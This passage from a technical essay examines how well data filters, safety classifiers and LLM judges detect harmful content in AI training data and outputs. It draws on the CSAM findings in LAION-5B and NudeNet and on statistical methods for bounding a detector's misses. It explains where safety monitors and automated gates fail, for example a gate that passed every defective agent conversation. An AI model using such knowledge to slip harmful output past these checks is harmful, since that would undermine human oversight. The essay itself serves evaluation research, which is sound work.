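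O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps a large obstacle. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect getting good training material to be harder, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and exams.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each abstract along with its question. A model connected to a search engine could use the text it found in the same way. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A developer could truthfully say that a filtered model had not learned the material, but not that it was unable to help someone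 who already had the papers.

Suppressing knowledge during training can make a model more resistant to learning the material later than simply leaving it out does. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of a model's training data and also interrupted the training with steps that actively suppressed medical knowledge. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they needed for a model that had only been filtered. This protection is useful, but it complicates using fine-tuning to test for absence, because slow learning doesn't simply measure how little a model knows.

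### A data filter is also a detector

Somebody has to decide which documents or images to leave out of the training data, and for billions of items that means using a detector. Whatever the detector misses goes into the model. The construction view was supposed to avoid relying on a detector that makes mistakes, but it still relies on one to examine the training data instead of the outputs.

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the sensitive documents in a test set. The pretraining data contained about 410 million documents. If 1% of them were sensitive, a filter that missed 2% of those would let about 82,000 through.

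The 98% may also be too high for web text. Most of the sensitive test documents were scientific papers, or rewritten versions of them, from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms. O'Brien and colleagues added web documents to make the test more varied, but they took these from documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so they could find false alarms but hardly any misses. The blocklist might miss a lecture transcript or forum post that explained the same biology in everyday words, and the test would not have shown how often that happens.

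Such misses have happened with image datasets. LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. LAION (2023) says it had applied "rigorous filters" for illegal content before releasing its datasets.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared the images with fingerprints of known abuse images, looked for pictures similar to those already found, and used classifiers. Outside organisations verified the new candidates. There were 1,008 validated links, or about one in six million. LAION withdrew the dataset.

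LAION (2024) then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known material, and Thiel supplied another list. LAION removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008. Many of the others were probably dead. LAION describes the new dataset as cleaned of "known links to suspected CSAM" but concedes that current filters alone cannot guarantee that a web dataset is free of such material.

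The evidence supports this careful claim. Elsewhere in the announcement, LAION also says that the count refutes suggestions of many thousands of links. A count of matches cannot refute them, because an image on none of the lists produces no match. LAION's own figures show how much a list can miss. The two organisations' fingerprints accounted for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Thiel's list. This may be partly because exact fingerprints change whenever somebody resizes or re-saves a picture. If LAION had relied on the 16 million fingerprints alone, the dataset would have passed its check with those links still in it.

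The detectors have training data too. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported on the more than 700,000 images behind NudeNet, a detector that many studies of concept erasure rely on. The Centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims it could identify or already knew of. The Centre did not look for abuse material that was new to it, so the figure of 680 covers only what it recognised and is not an estimate of the total.

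The NudeNet collection had been available for download since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited or used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Apart from how often NudeNet misses nudity, its history shows that wide use by researchers is poor evidence that a dataset is clean.

### When making the material scarce is enough

Defenders of filtering can reply that a filter does not have to catch everything. A model learns a fact from the documents that state it, and if a filter removes 98% of them, the rest may be too few to learn from. *Deep Ignorance* gives some support to this. Its blocklist certainly missed some sensitive documents, and the versions with a classifier let more through. Yet on separately rated answers, every filtered model scored within about two points of guessing. If the result had depended on removing nearly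 every sensitive document, the looser filters should have done visibly worse.

How scarce the material has to be probably depends on what it is. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small subset of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. A model can put an insult together from ordinary language, but it is much less likely to guess an unfamiliar laboratory result. In earlier work, other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour.

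Images may be more like the toxic language. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* describes a study, led by Ana-Maria Cretu, of a common proposal to remove all pictures of children from training data so that a model cannot depict their abuse. The study found that this gives only limited protection. It used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, to test what the models could still draw. Detectors missed some pictures of children, and when a small percentage remained, generating the substitute took only a few more attempts than with an unfiltered model. The rest of the training data presumably supplied most of what the model needed, since children look much like adults and adults wear glasses.

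Scarcity also doesn't help when the claim is about the dataset itself. The abuse images that the Canadian Centre found made up about one in a thousand of the images in the NudeNet collection. That may be too few to affect what a model learns, but anyone who had called the collection free of abuse images would have been wrong, and anyone who shared it was sharing pictures of real victims. Scarcity gives little assurance about backdoors either, because an attacker can design poisoned examples to have a large effect in small numbers and to get past a content filter.

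Where scarcity might be enough, a developer still has to test the trained model to find out. O'Brien and colleagues did this with exams, attacks and fine-tuning, which are the methods of the rival views. A record of filtering can make those tests more informative, because it gives a reason for confidence before they begin. With conservative Bayesian inference, a developer who can justify more initial confidence needs fewer clean outputs to reach the same conclusion. But a filter justifies that confidence only if the developer knows roughly how much it missed.

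## Whether a detector's misses can be counted

The other three views also depend on knowing how much a detector misses. A developer can estimate this by having people read some of the unflagged cases, by planting harmful cases and counting how many the detector flags, or by comparing what two detectors find.

### Reading a sample of the unflagged cases

Suppose a detector leaves 100,000 outputs unflagged, and people check the ones it flagged and confirm that 200 are unsafe. They then read a random 1,000 of the unflagged outputs and find that all are safe. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged outputs, or about 300, could still be unsafe at 95% confidence. The detector may have caught only 200 of 500 unsafe outputs, a sensitivity of 40%. If people read 10,000 unflagged outputs instead and find that all are safe, the limit falls to about 30 misses and the sensitivity is at least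 87%.

Such an audit is very useful because a random sample can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. But it works worst for the strongest claims of absence, where the detector flagged nothing. If the audit also finds nothing, it cannot show that the detector would have flagged an unsafe output had there been one. The 1,000 readings still put the rate of unsafe outputs below 0.3%, but they would have done so without a detector.

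The readers also make mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) uses a set of 1,000 chatbot responses, 650 of which experts had judged toxic. Three human annotators caught between 79% and 86% of the toxic ones. If the readers in the audit catch 80% of unsafe outputs, the upper limit on misses rises from 300 to 375, and the detector's sensitivity could be as low as 35%.

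Even so, audits can find misses that agreement between detectors would hide. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines four language-model systems that looked for financial thresholds in the debt agreements companies describe in their annual reports. Other language models then read 220 reports that none of the four systems had flagged, and found a threshold in 16. The paper estimates that all four systems missed the same one in eight reports with a threshold, so none could have a sensitivity above about 88%. The estimate depends on how a threshold is defined. About 5% of the unflagged reports contained one under a broad definition and about 1% under a narrow one. The estimate also leaves out any thresholds that the second group of models missed.

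### Planting known cases

Testers can mix known unsafe images into the batch that the detector checks, instead of waiting for rare failures. This is called *seeding*, and it applies the idea of a positive control to single outputs. A detector with sensitivity s catches all 20 seeds with probability s^20. Setting this to 0.05 gives a lower limit on s of 0.05^(1/20), or 0.86, at 95% confidence. If the detector misses one of the 20, the limit drops to 0.78. To show a sensitivity of at least 0.95, it would have to catch 59 out of 59.

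Seeding is easy, but the result applies only to cases like the seeds. Suppose half of a model's unsafe images resemble the seeds and the detector misses all the others. If it catches 20 out of 20 seeds, that shows only that its overall sensitivity is at least 0.43. Catching 1,000 out of 1,000 would raise that lower bound to almost 0.5, but no number of similar seeds could raise it above that.

The easiest seeds to collect are often the least informative. If a developer takes seeds from images that an earlier detector flagged, every seed is an image that at least one detector could recognise. A better set would include examples that people found without a detector, but the developer would still have to argue that the model's remaining failures resemble those examples.

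### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch carries the mark. This method, *capture-recapture*, also works with two detectors. Suppose detector A finds 40 unsafe images, detector B finds 30, and 24 images are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.6. If B's 30 finds are 60% of the total, the total is 50:

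estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the detectors found 46 different images, so the estimate implies both missed another four. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have long used the same method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's finds as a catch. It also explains that false finds inflate the estimate. If the six images that only B flagged were false alarms, the calculation without them would give 40 × 24 ÷ 24, or 40. Checking the flags can correct this.

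Checking the flags does not help with images that neither detector can recognise. If there are 50 such images on top of the estimated 50, the true total is 100, but the three counts and the estimate stay the same. A's sensitivity then appears to be 0.8 when it is actually 0.4.

The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find an image that A missed as one that A found. An analyst who doubts this can assume a limit on the difference. If B is half as likely to find the images that A missed, its six extra finds are 30% of those images instead of 60%. A then missed 20 images, and the total is 60. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions methods that turn such a limit into a range of totals. It also cites a test of capture-recapture on language-model judges in which the intervals were valid but too wide to be useful.

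Language models' misses are unlikely to be independent because the models learn from much the same material. In the toxicity data of Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, three language models had sensitivities of about 0.80, 0.66 and 0.35. If their misses were independent, 4.5% of the toxic responses would be missed by all three, but the actual share was 14.2%.

Mixing different kinds of detector may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge, had made with high confidence. Three language-model judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats would have been expected. A possible explanation in the paper is that all the judges applied the same written criterion, while the correct label departed from it. If so, two detectors that use the same definition of harm would both miss the harms it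 leaves out.

The same problem appears when models look for faults in scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings by 45 scientists of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The criticisms overlapped by 21% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of the extra overlap may come from faults that are easy to spot, but such faults also make capture-recapture underestimate the total. Someone who treated two AI reviewers as independent would conclude too readily that the reviewers had found most of a paper's faults.

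### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Once testers have estimates of sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the share of cases that a detector flags. In the identity that connects the apparent rate to the true rate, collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

and solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*:

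true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if nothing were harmful. The denominator is the rate at which the detector flags harmful cases minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. If the two rates are equal, the flags carry no information about harm and the formula is undefined.

In the earlier example, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99 flagged 1.59% of 10,000 images. The correction gives (0.0159 − 0.01) ÷ 0.59, or 1%, which is the true rate. If the testers wrongly assumed a specificity of 1, they would get 2.65%, and if they assumed 0.98, they would get a negative number. When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can affect the estimate more than anything else, which is a good reason to have people check the flags.

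### What it costs to estimate the error rates

Testers usually estimate a judge's error rates from a *calibration set*, a collection of cases that people have labelled and the judge has also scored. These estimates are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula. Write a for the apparent rate, t for the corrected rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. With n test cases and a calibration set of m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful cases, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

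[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

Suppose the testers in the example had estimated both error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless images. The corrected rate would still be 1%, but its 95% interval would run from 0 to about 4.3%. The 100 harmless images account for 98% of the variance, so testing another million outputs would barely narrow the interval. With 10,000 harmless images, it would shrink to roughly 0.5% to 1.5%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then dividing the remaining labels between harmless and harmful cases to make the interval as short as possible. Here, their rule gives about ten harmless cases to each harmful one.

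This formula works poorly when a detector flags nothing. It multiplies the uncertainty about sensitivity by t², which is then close to zero, so the interval barely reflects the uncertainty that matters most for a claim of absence.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test converts the limit on true failures into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose a developer wants to certify a failure rate below 25% using 10,000 judged answers and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The model would pass with up to 26.8% of its answers flagged if those two figures were known exactly, but only up to 22.1% if they were estimated from 100 human-labelled answers, 25 of them failures. To pass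 in the second case, its true failure rate would have to be at most about 17%, instead of 24%.

A simple test on the 100 human labels alone would pass a model with about 18% failures, so the 10,000 judged answers add almost nothing in this case. Feng and colleagues show that their method beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, and none of them beat human labels alone, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

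Part of the trouble is that the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by a small number when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with methods that start from the human result on a random sample of outputs. These methods adjust that result by the difference between the judge's scores on the sample and on the remaining outputs, and give the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the other methods. On real votes between chatbots, they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for the best alternatives.

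These alternatives are clearly better for comparing chatbots, where each answer wins a large share of the votes. They help less with rare harms. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 100 contains one unsafe output on average, so estimating the rate requires checking many outputs, much like auditing the unflagged cases.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can use a calibration set in which half the cases are harmful, even if only 1% of the test outputs are. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the share of harmful cases differs between the two sets, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Several competing methods become biased when the shares differ.

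Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly the correction can fail when that condition does not hold. He compared two language models on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The denominator of the correction was 0.38 when the judge graded Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when it graded Gemma's. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one calibration set for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate calibration sets, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

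Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, its specificity and the denominator, all with intervals, and weakening the claim when the denominator is small. When comparing two models, he adds, their denominators should also be close. This is sensible advice, but good diagnostics do not guarantee a correct answer. In his mathematics example, the two models were almost equally accurate and the diagnostics looked fairly favourable, but the shared correction still wrongly put one model clearly behind.

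### Limits instead of exact error rates

A developer who cannot determine a judge's error rates exactly may still be able to set limits on them. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges drawn from the human labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the simpler methods they tested. The ranges are deliberately narrow. Each has a 75% probability of containing the true value, and a range that misses it biases the result. Narrow ranges may suit a best estimate, but a public claim of absence needs a limit that is seldom wrong.

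Chen, Rambachan and Tamer address the second need. They first prove that, without restrictions on the judges' errors, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 1, however many judges agree. It does not help to assume only that judges flag harmful cases at least as often as harmless ones, because that allows them to flag both equally often. But if the sensitivity is at least some positive number L, the detector flags at least L × true rate of all cases, and so

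true rate ≤ apparent rate ÷ L

The bound needs no assumption about false alarms, because they can only make it looser. In the toxicity data, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses, and the labelled examples put its sensitivity at 0.755 or more, so the true rate could be at most 74.4%. A similar limit on specificity showed that the rate was at least 46.8%. The actual rate was 65%.

### An automated gate that flagged nothing

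In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Their automated gate, which passes or fails each conversation, flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch. This was very weak evidence that the agent had made no mistakes, because people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

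The language-model judge behind the gate often recognised the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the contents of the cart or the step at which a customer confirms the order. But its scoring form had only three categories: the customer's intent, personalisation and "brand voice", the tone the company wants. The judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. It also used that category for a type of conversation in which a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order.

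Nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate, so even a better form would not have changed the result. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule in the code. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate reported 121 failures, all because the agent had not responded.

Detection took several steps, as with the farmer's report of foot and mouth disease, and one step had a sensitivity of zero. Testing the judge alone could still have given an encouraging figure. If testers had sent 20 conversations with known cart errors through the whole system, they would have seen all 20 pass and known that something was wrong, even without knowing why.

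The figure of 23 is probably too low. It comes from one analyst's reading, and when two people independently labelled another 80 conversations, one flagged 15 and the other 9. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect. The batch also contained more complicated orders than the agent would normally receive, so ordinary customers might encounter fewer defects.

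### Whether a reading of zero permits a bound

Zhang and colleagues generalize from this case, arguing that someone who sees only a 0% failure rate from a judge "cannot bound the true rate at all" without independent human data. When the apparent rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that this is correct if the detector's sensitivity is unknown. The gate's sensitivity to the defects that people found in the ordering agent was close to zero by design, so its clean record gave no useful limit.

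When the rate from a gate is zero, the correction doesn't give a useful estimate of the true rate, but a developer can still calculate an upper bound if the gate's sensitivity has a positive lower limit. That limit has to come from independent data, such as seeds that people have labelled, but nobody has to label the conversations under test. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say, without any condition on sensitivity, that a near-zero rate from a gate is uninformative about the true rate.

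A different gate might catch 20 out of 20 seeded defects and then flag none of 100 conversations. To have 95% confidence in the combined result, the developer can use 97.5% for each part. The gate's sensitivity is then at least 0.83, and the rate of flags is below 3.6%. Dividing that rate by 0.83 gives an upper bound of 4.4% on the share of defective conversations. If the developer could show only that the sensitivity was at least 0.05, the bound would be 72%, which is valid but nearly useless. Either bound holds only if the gate's sensitivity to the agent's real defects is at least the lower limit used, and catching 20 seeded cart errors would not establish that for a missed allergy.

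## Whether detector error rates hold on generated images

A lower limit on a detector's sensitivity is useful only if it holds for the cases being tested. There is good reason to doubt this for image generators. Several widely used detectors were trained on photographs, but researchers use them to score images from edited generators, and the editing often lowers image quality.

### How the detectors decide

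NudeNet draws a box around each body part it finds and gives the box a label, such as "exposed breast", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A picture counts as unsafe if at least one box has a label on the researcher's list and a confidence above the researcher's threshold.

Q16 and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker judge the picture as a whole. Both rely on CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a picture's embedding tends to point in nearly the same direction as that of a caption that fits it. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b,

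similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Q16 has two reference embeddings, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones, and gives each picture the label of the closer one. Both come from training on labelled photographs, so neither corresponds to a written sentence. The safety checker compares each picture with 17 fixed "sensitive concepts" and blocks it if it is closer to any of them than that concept's threshold allows. The checker's makers did not publish the concepts, so other researchers had to reverse-engineer them.

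These designs miss different things. NudeNet can miss a body part that is small or badly drawn. The safety checker can pass a nude figure in a busy scene, because it represents the whole picture with a single embedding, which may be far from the embedding for "nudity".

Newer evaluators are vision-language models. The researcher sends the picture with a written instruction and reads the verdict from the reply. The instruction can define harm, but its wording affects the score. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested three instructions on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model of this kind, and scored each by F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity S as 2PS ÷ (P + S). A bare request to classify the picture as safe or unsafe scored 0.61, while two instructions that included a definition of unsafe content scored 0.68 and 0.71. When a model refused to answer, the researchers counted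 the picture as unsafe, which is reasonable but increases the harm reported by an evaluator that refuses easily.

### What counts as nudity

Across papers from 2026, the confidence threshold set for NudeNet ranges from 0.45 to 0.8. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, which proposes an erasure method named PAIR, uses 0.7. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, use 0.6 for most of their tests of another erasure method, but 0.45 for a set of adversarial prompts named MMA, following earlier work. The lists of labels also differ. The PAIR paper uses four labels (the anus, female breasts, and male and female genitals), and Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, add buttocks to those four.

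Suppose NudeNet detects a bare breast in a picture with a confidence of 0.65 and a bare belly with a confidence of 0.9. With the four labels, the picture counts as clean at a threshold of 0.7 but as nudity at 0.6. If bellies also count, as they did in the study with the dog photographs, the picture counts as nudity at either threshold, and so does a picture of somebody in a bikini.

The choice of detection threshold can matter even within a single table. Farashah and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 1.14% for their method and 1.18% for its closest rival, DES. Each average combines the MMA result, scored at a threshold of 0.45, with two results scored at 0.6. A difference of 0.04 percentage points would mean little anyway, but these averages also mix two definitions of nudity.

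The detection count for the original model also differs between studies. In the ActErase study, NudeNet detected 665 body parts in the original model's images. Farashah and colleagues used the same number of prompts and report that their method, TEA, removed more than 99% of the detections and left 8, so they must have started with more than 800. Different detector settings or generator versions could explain the difference. The 6 body parts left by ActErase and the 8 left by TEA are therefore probably results from two different tests.

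### Photographs and generated pictures

Developers rarely know how often their detector errs on generated pictures, and may have to rely on figures for photographs. Qu and colleagues tested whether such figures carry over. They collected about 10,000 pictures, half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-made images, labelled them by hand, and ran eight detectors on them. The table gives F1 scores for sexual content. (Q16 is missing because it does not cover that category.)

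| Detector | Learned from | Photographs and other web images | AI-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | Real images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-made images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | General material | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | General material | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | General material | 0.866 | 0.827 |

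These detectors are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. The two trained only on real images did worse on AI-made ones, while the one trained on AI-made images did better on them. LLaVA, a vision-language model, improved by almost 0.2. Generated images are therefore harder for some detectors and easier for others, and a correction worked out for one detector will not suit another. An F1 score also does not show whether the misses or the false alarms have changed, so it cannot be used in the formula for an upper bound.

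Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the AI-generated images the detectors missed were in an artistic style or were grids of smaller pictures. To test this, they repainted real unsafe photographs in the style of an oil painting, at six strengths, and rearranged them into grids. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grid larger. Only 17 originals passed a check that the repainting had not changed the content. The researchers had also chosen photographs that the detectors classified correctly, so any change could only lower accuracy, which makes the gradual decline better evidence than the drop itself.

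The benchmark may understate the problem. The researchers excluded pictures that the annotators could not classify, for example because of blur. This removed 29% of the AI-made pictures but only 13% of the real ones, so the test left out some of the pictures on which a detector would struggle most. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

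*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Five trained raters judged each of about 1,500 submitted pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged only 40% of those that most raters called unsafe.

The contest also collected violent and hateful pictures, while the checker mainly targets sexual content, so this figure doesn't measure the checker's sensitivity to nudity. But that mismatch explains only part of the result. The checker flagged about 450 pictures in all, while most raters called 769 sexually explicit. Even if all the flagged pictures were among those 769, the checker caught at most about 58% of them. A set of unpublished commercial classifiers caught 99.5% of the sexual pictures in the same collection, but only 58.8% of the violent ones.

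The contest was a hard test because participants were looking for unusual failures, and the generators already had some safety filtering, which may have removed the easy cases. But a developer who tests an edited model with adversarial prompts is in much the same position, because the images that matter are the ones the model still produces after an edit meant to remove them.

### Misses on damaged pictures

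Chen and colleagues measured how often the two most common detectors, NudeNet and the safety checker, failed on pictures from five image generators. Depending on the generator, NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of the unsafe pictures, and the safety checker missed between 3.2% and 6.4%. NudeNet wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of safe pictures, while the safety checker wrongly flagged up to 5.6%.

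Misses on this scale would only slightly weaken a statistical claim. If NudeNet misses 14.4%, its sensitivity is 0.856, and the upper bound after 1,000 clean pictures rises from 0.30% to 0.35%. A developer could use the worst of the five figures and generate a few more pictures to compensate. But the miss rate varied by a factor of three even among generators that had not been edited to suppress nudity, so there is little reason to expect it to stay below 14.4% for edited ones.

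There is also reason to expect more misses because NudeNet often failed when the picture was low quality or the body parts were small. Chen and colleagues noticed this when they gave the generators reference pictures, altered to provoke nudity, and increased the weight of the reference. This should have produced more nudity, but for one generator, the rate at which NudeNet found nudity fell from 82.2% to 70.6% as the weight rose from 0.75 to 1, while the safety checker's rate stayed at about 95%. Picture quality had dropped, and the researchers think NudeNet could no longer find body parts that were still there. They warn that this makes a system look safer than it is.

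Erasure often also damages pictures, as SalUn did in the VisualErase test. In the comparison by Farashah and colleagues, attacks on SalUn succeeded only 4.03% of the time on average, but its pictures had an FID of 36.4, while none of the other ten methods exceeded 14.4. If some nudity remains but is too badly drawn for NudeNet to detect, an attack that restores picture quality might also make the nudity recognisable again.

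### Two detectors on the same pictures

The clearest test of a detector is to run a second one on the same pictures. The PAIR paper does this with NudeNet and ImageGuard for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six edited versions. ImageGuard is a vision-language evaluator that its authors prefer because earlier work had found that NudeNet often misjudges synthetic images. The percentages are consistent with 300 pictures per model.

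| Model | Flagged by ImageGuard | Flagged by NudeNet | NudeNet's rate ÷ ImageGuard's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.00% | 29.67% | 0.58 |
| SPM | 25.00% | 14.00% | 0.56 |
| Co-Erasing | 8.33% | 3.67% | 0.44 |
| ESD | 8.00% | 3.00% | 0.38 |
| AGE | 8.00% | 4.33% | 0.54 |
| RECE | 6.33% | 4.67% | 0.74 |
| PAIR | 2.67% | 1.33% | 0.50 |

NudeNet flagged fewer pictures than ImageGuard for every model. If ImageGuard were always right and NudeNet raised no false alarms, the last column would be NudeNet's sensitivity, and a developer could divide NudeNet's rate by it to recover the true rate. But the developer would need to know the sensitivity for each edited model. If the developer instead measured it on the original model, where unsafe pictures are plentiful, and got 0.58, the corrected rates would be wrong. ESD's 3.00% would become 5.2%, which is below the 8% ImageGuard found, and RECE's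 rate would become 8.0%, which is above ImageGuard's 6.33%.

Some of this variation may be chance, because the counts are small. The figures for ESD amount to 9 pictures against 24, and the figures for RECE to 14 against 19. But the correction assumes that a detector makes the same errors on every model it scores, and these numbers don't support that assumption.

ImageGuard may also be wrong, though a rough positive control gives some evidence in its favour. To make training material, the PAIR researchers generated 1,100 pictures from prompts that openly asked for nudity, and ImageGuard failed to find any in only 27 of them, or 2.5%. This suggests that it rarely misses the plain nudes that an unedited model generates. It doesn't rule out false alarms, since a detector that flagged every picture would have missed none. ImageGuard may also define nudity more broadly than NudeNet's four body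 parts, in which case both could be correct when they disagree about a picture.

A human study in the paper cannot show which detector was wrong, because the participants never had to say whether a given picture showed nudity. Fifty people saw the results of four methods side by side and picked the one that best removed nudity while keeping the rest of the scene. They chose PAIR's picture 49.2% of the time, while GPT-5.2, judging the same 50 cases, chose it 74.0% of the time.

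### Counting too little and counting too much

Whether a detector such as NudeNet overcounts or undercounts nudity depends on its settings and on how much nudity there is to find, so a developer can't assume its figures are a minimum. Suppose an original model produces nudity in 50% of pictures and an edited one in 2%. A strict detector setting has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.999. A loose setting, with a lower threshold or a longer list of body parts, has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95.

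| | True rate | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 30.1% | 47.5% |
| Edited model | 2% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

The strict setting undercounts nudity in both models' images. The loose setting slightly undercounts it for the original model but gives more than three times the true rate for the edited one, because false alarms outnumber misses when harm is rare. The edit appears to have removed 96% of the nudity under the strict setting, which happens to be correct, and 86% under the loose one. Two papers could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still report different reductions for the same model and detector.

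The VisualErase study contains an example of overcounting. Automated scoring flagged 36 of the 118 images in one set (31%), although none showed recognisable anatomy. Whether those flags were errors depends on the developer's claim. A developer who promises that users will not see naked bodies can fairly dismiss them. They are harder to dismiss if the developer claims that the model has lost the concept altogether and the images still look enough like nudes to trigger a detector.

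The study calibrated its scoring on 83 human labels, which is better than trusting the detector unchecked but gives only limited evidence of its accuracy. If half of those pictures were unsafe and the detector classified all 83 correctly, its sensitivity and specificity would each be at least 0.93 with 95% confidence. The detector could then still flag up to 7% of harmless pictures as unsafe, which is about the same as the rates measured with ImageGuard for most of the edited models above. If the labels were spread evenly over the nine edited models, each would have about nine, and nine correct answers out of nine would show only that the detector is right at least 72% of the time on pictures of that kind, with the same confidence.

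Vision-language evaluators can overcount badly in other categories. Qu and colleagues found that GPT-4V missed 14.4% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of harmless ones, while Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. At these error rates, if 1% of a generator's pictures were hateful, GPT-4V would flag 43% of all the pictures and Q16 would flag 17%. The harmless pictures in that test came from searches for hateful terms, so ordinary ones should cause fewer false alarms. GPT-4V might still be more useful than Q16 to a developer looking for a rare harm, provided people check what it flags.

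### Whether the ranking of methods survives

In the PAIR paper's results, changing the detector from ImageGuard to NudeNet changes the middle of the ranking but not the ends. PAIR has the lowest rate on both detectors and SPM the highest, but RECE drops from second of six to fifth, and Co-Erasing moves from fifth to third. This only partly supports an argument researchers sometimes make for using a flawed detector, which is that it treats all methods alike and so should still rank them correctly even if its rates are wrong.

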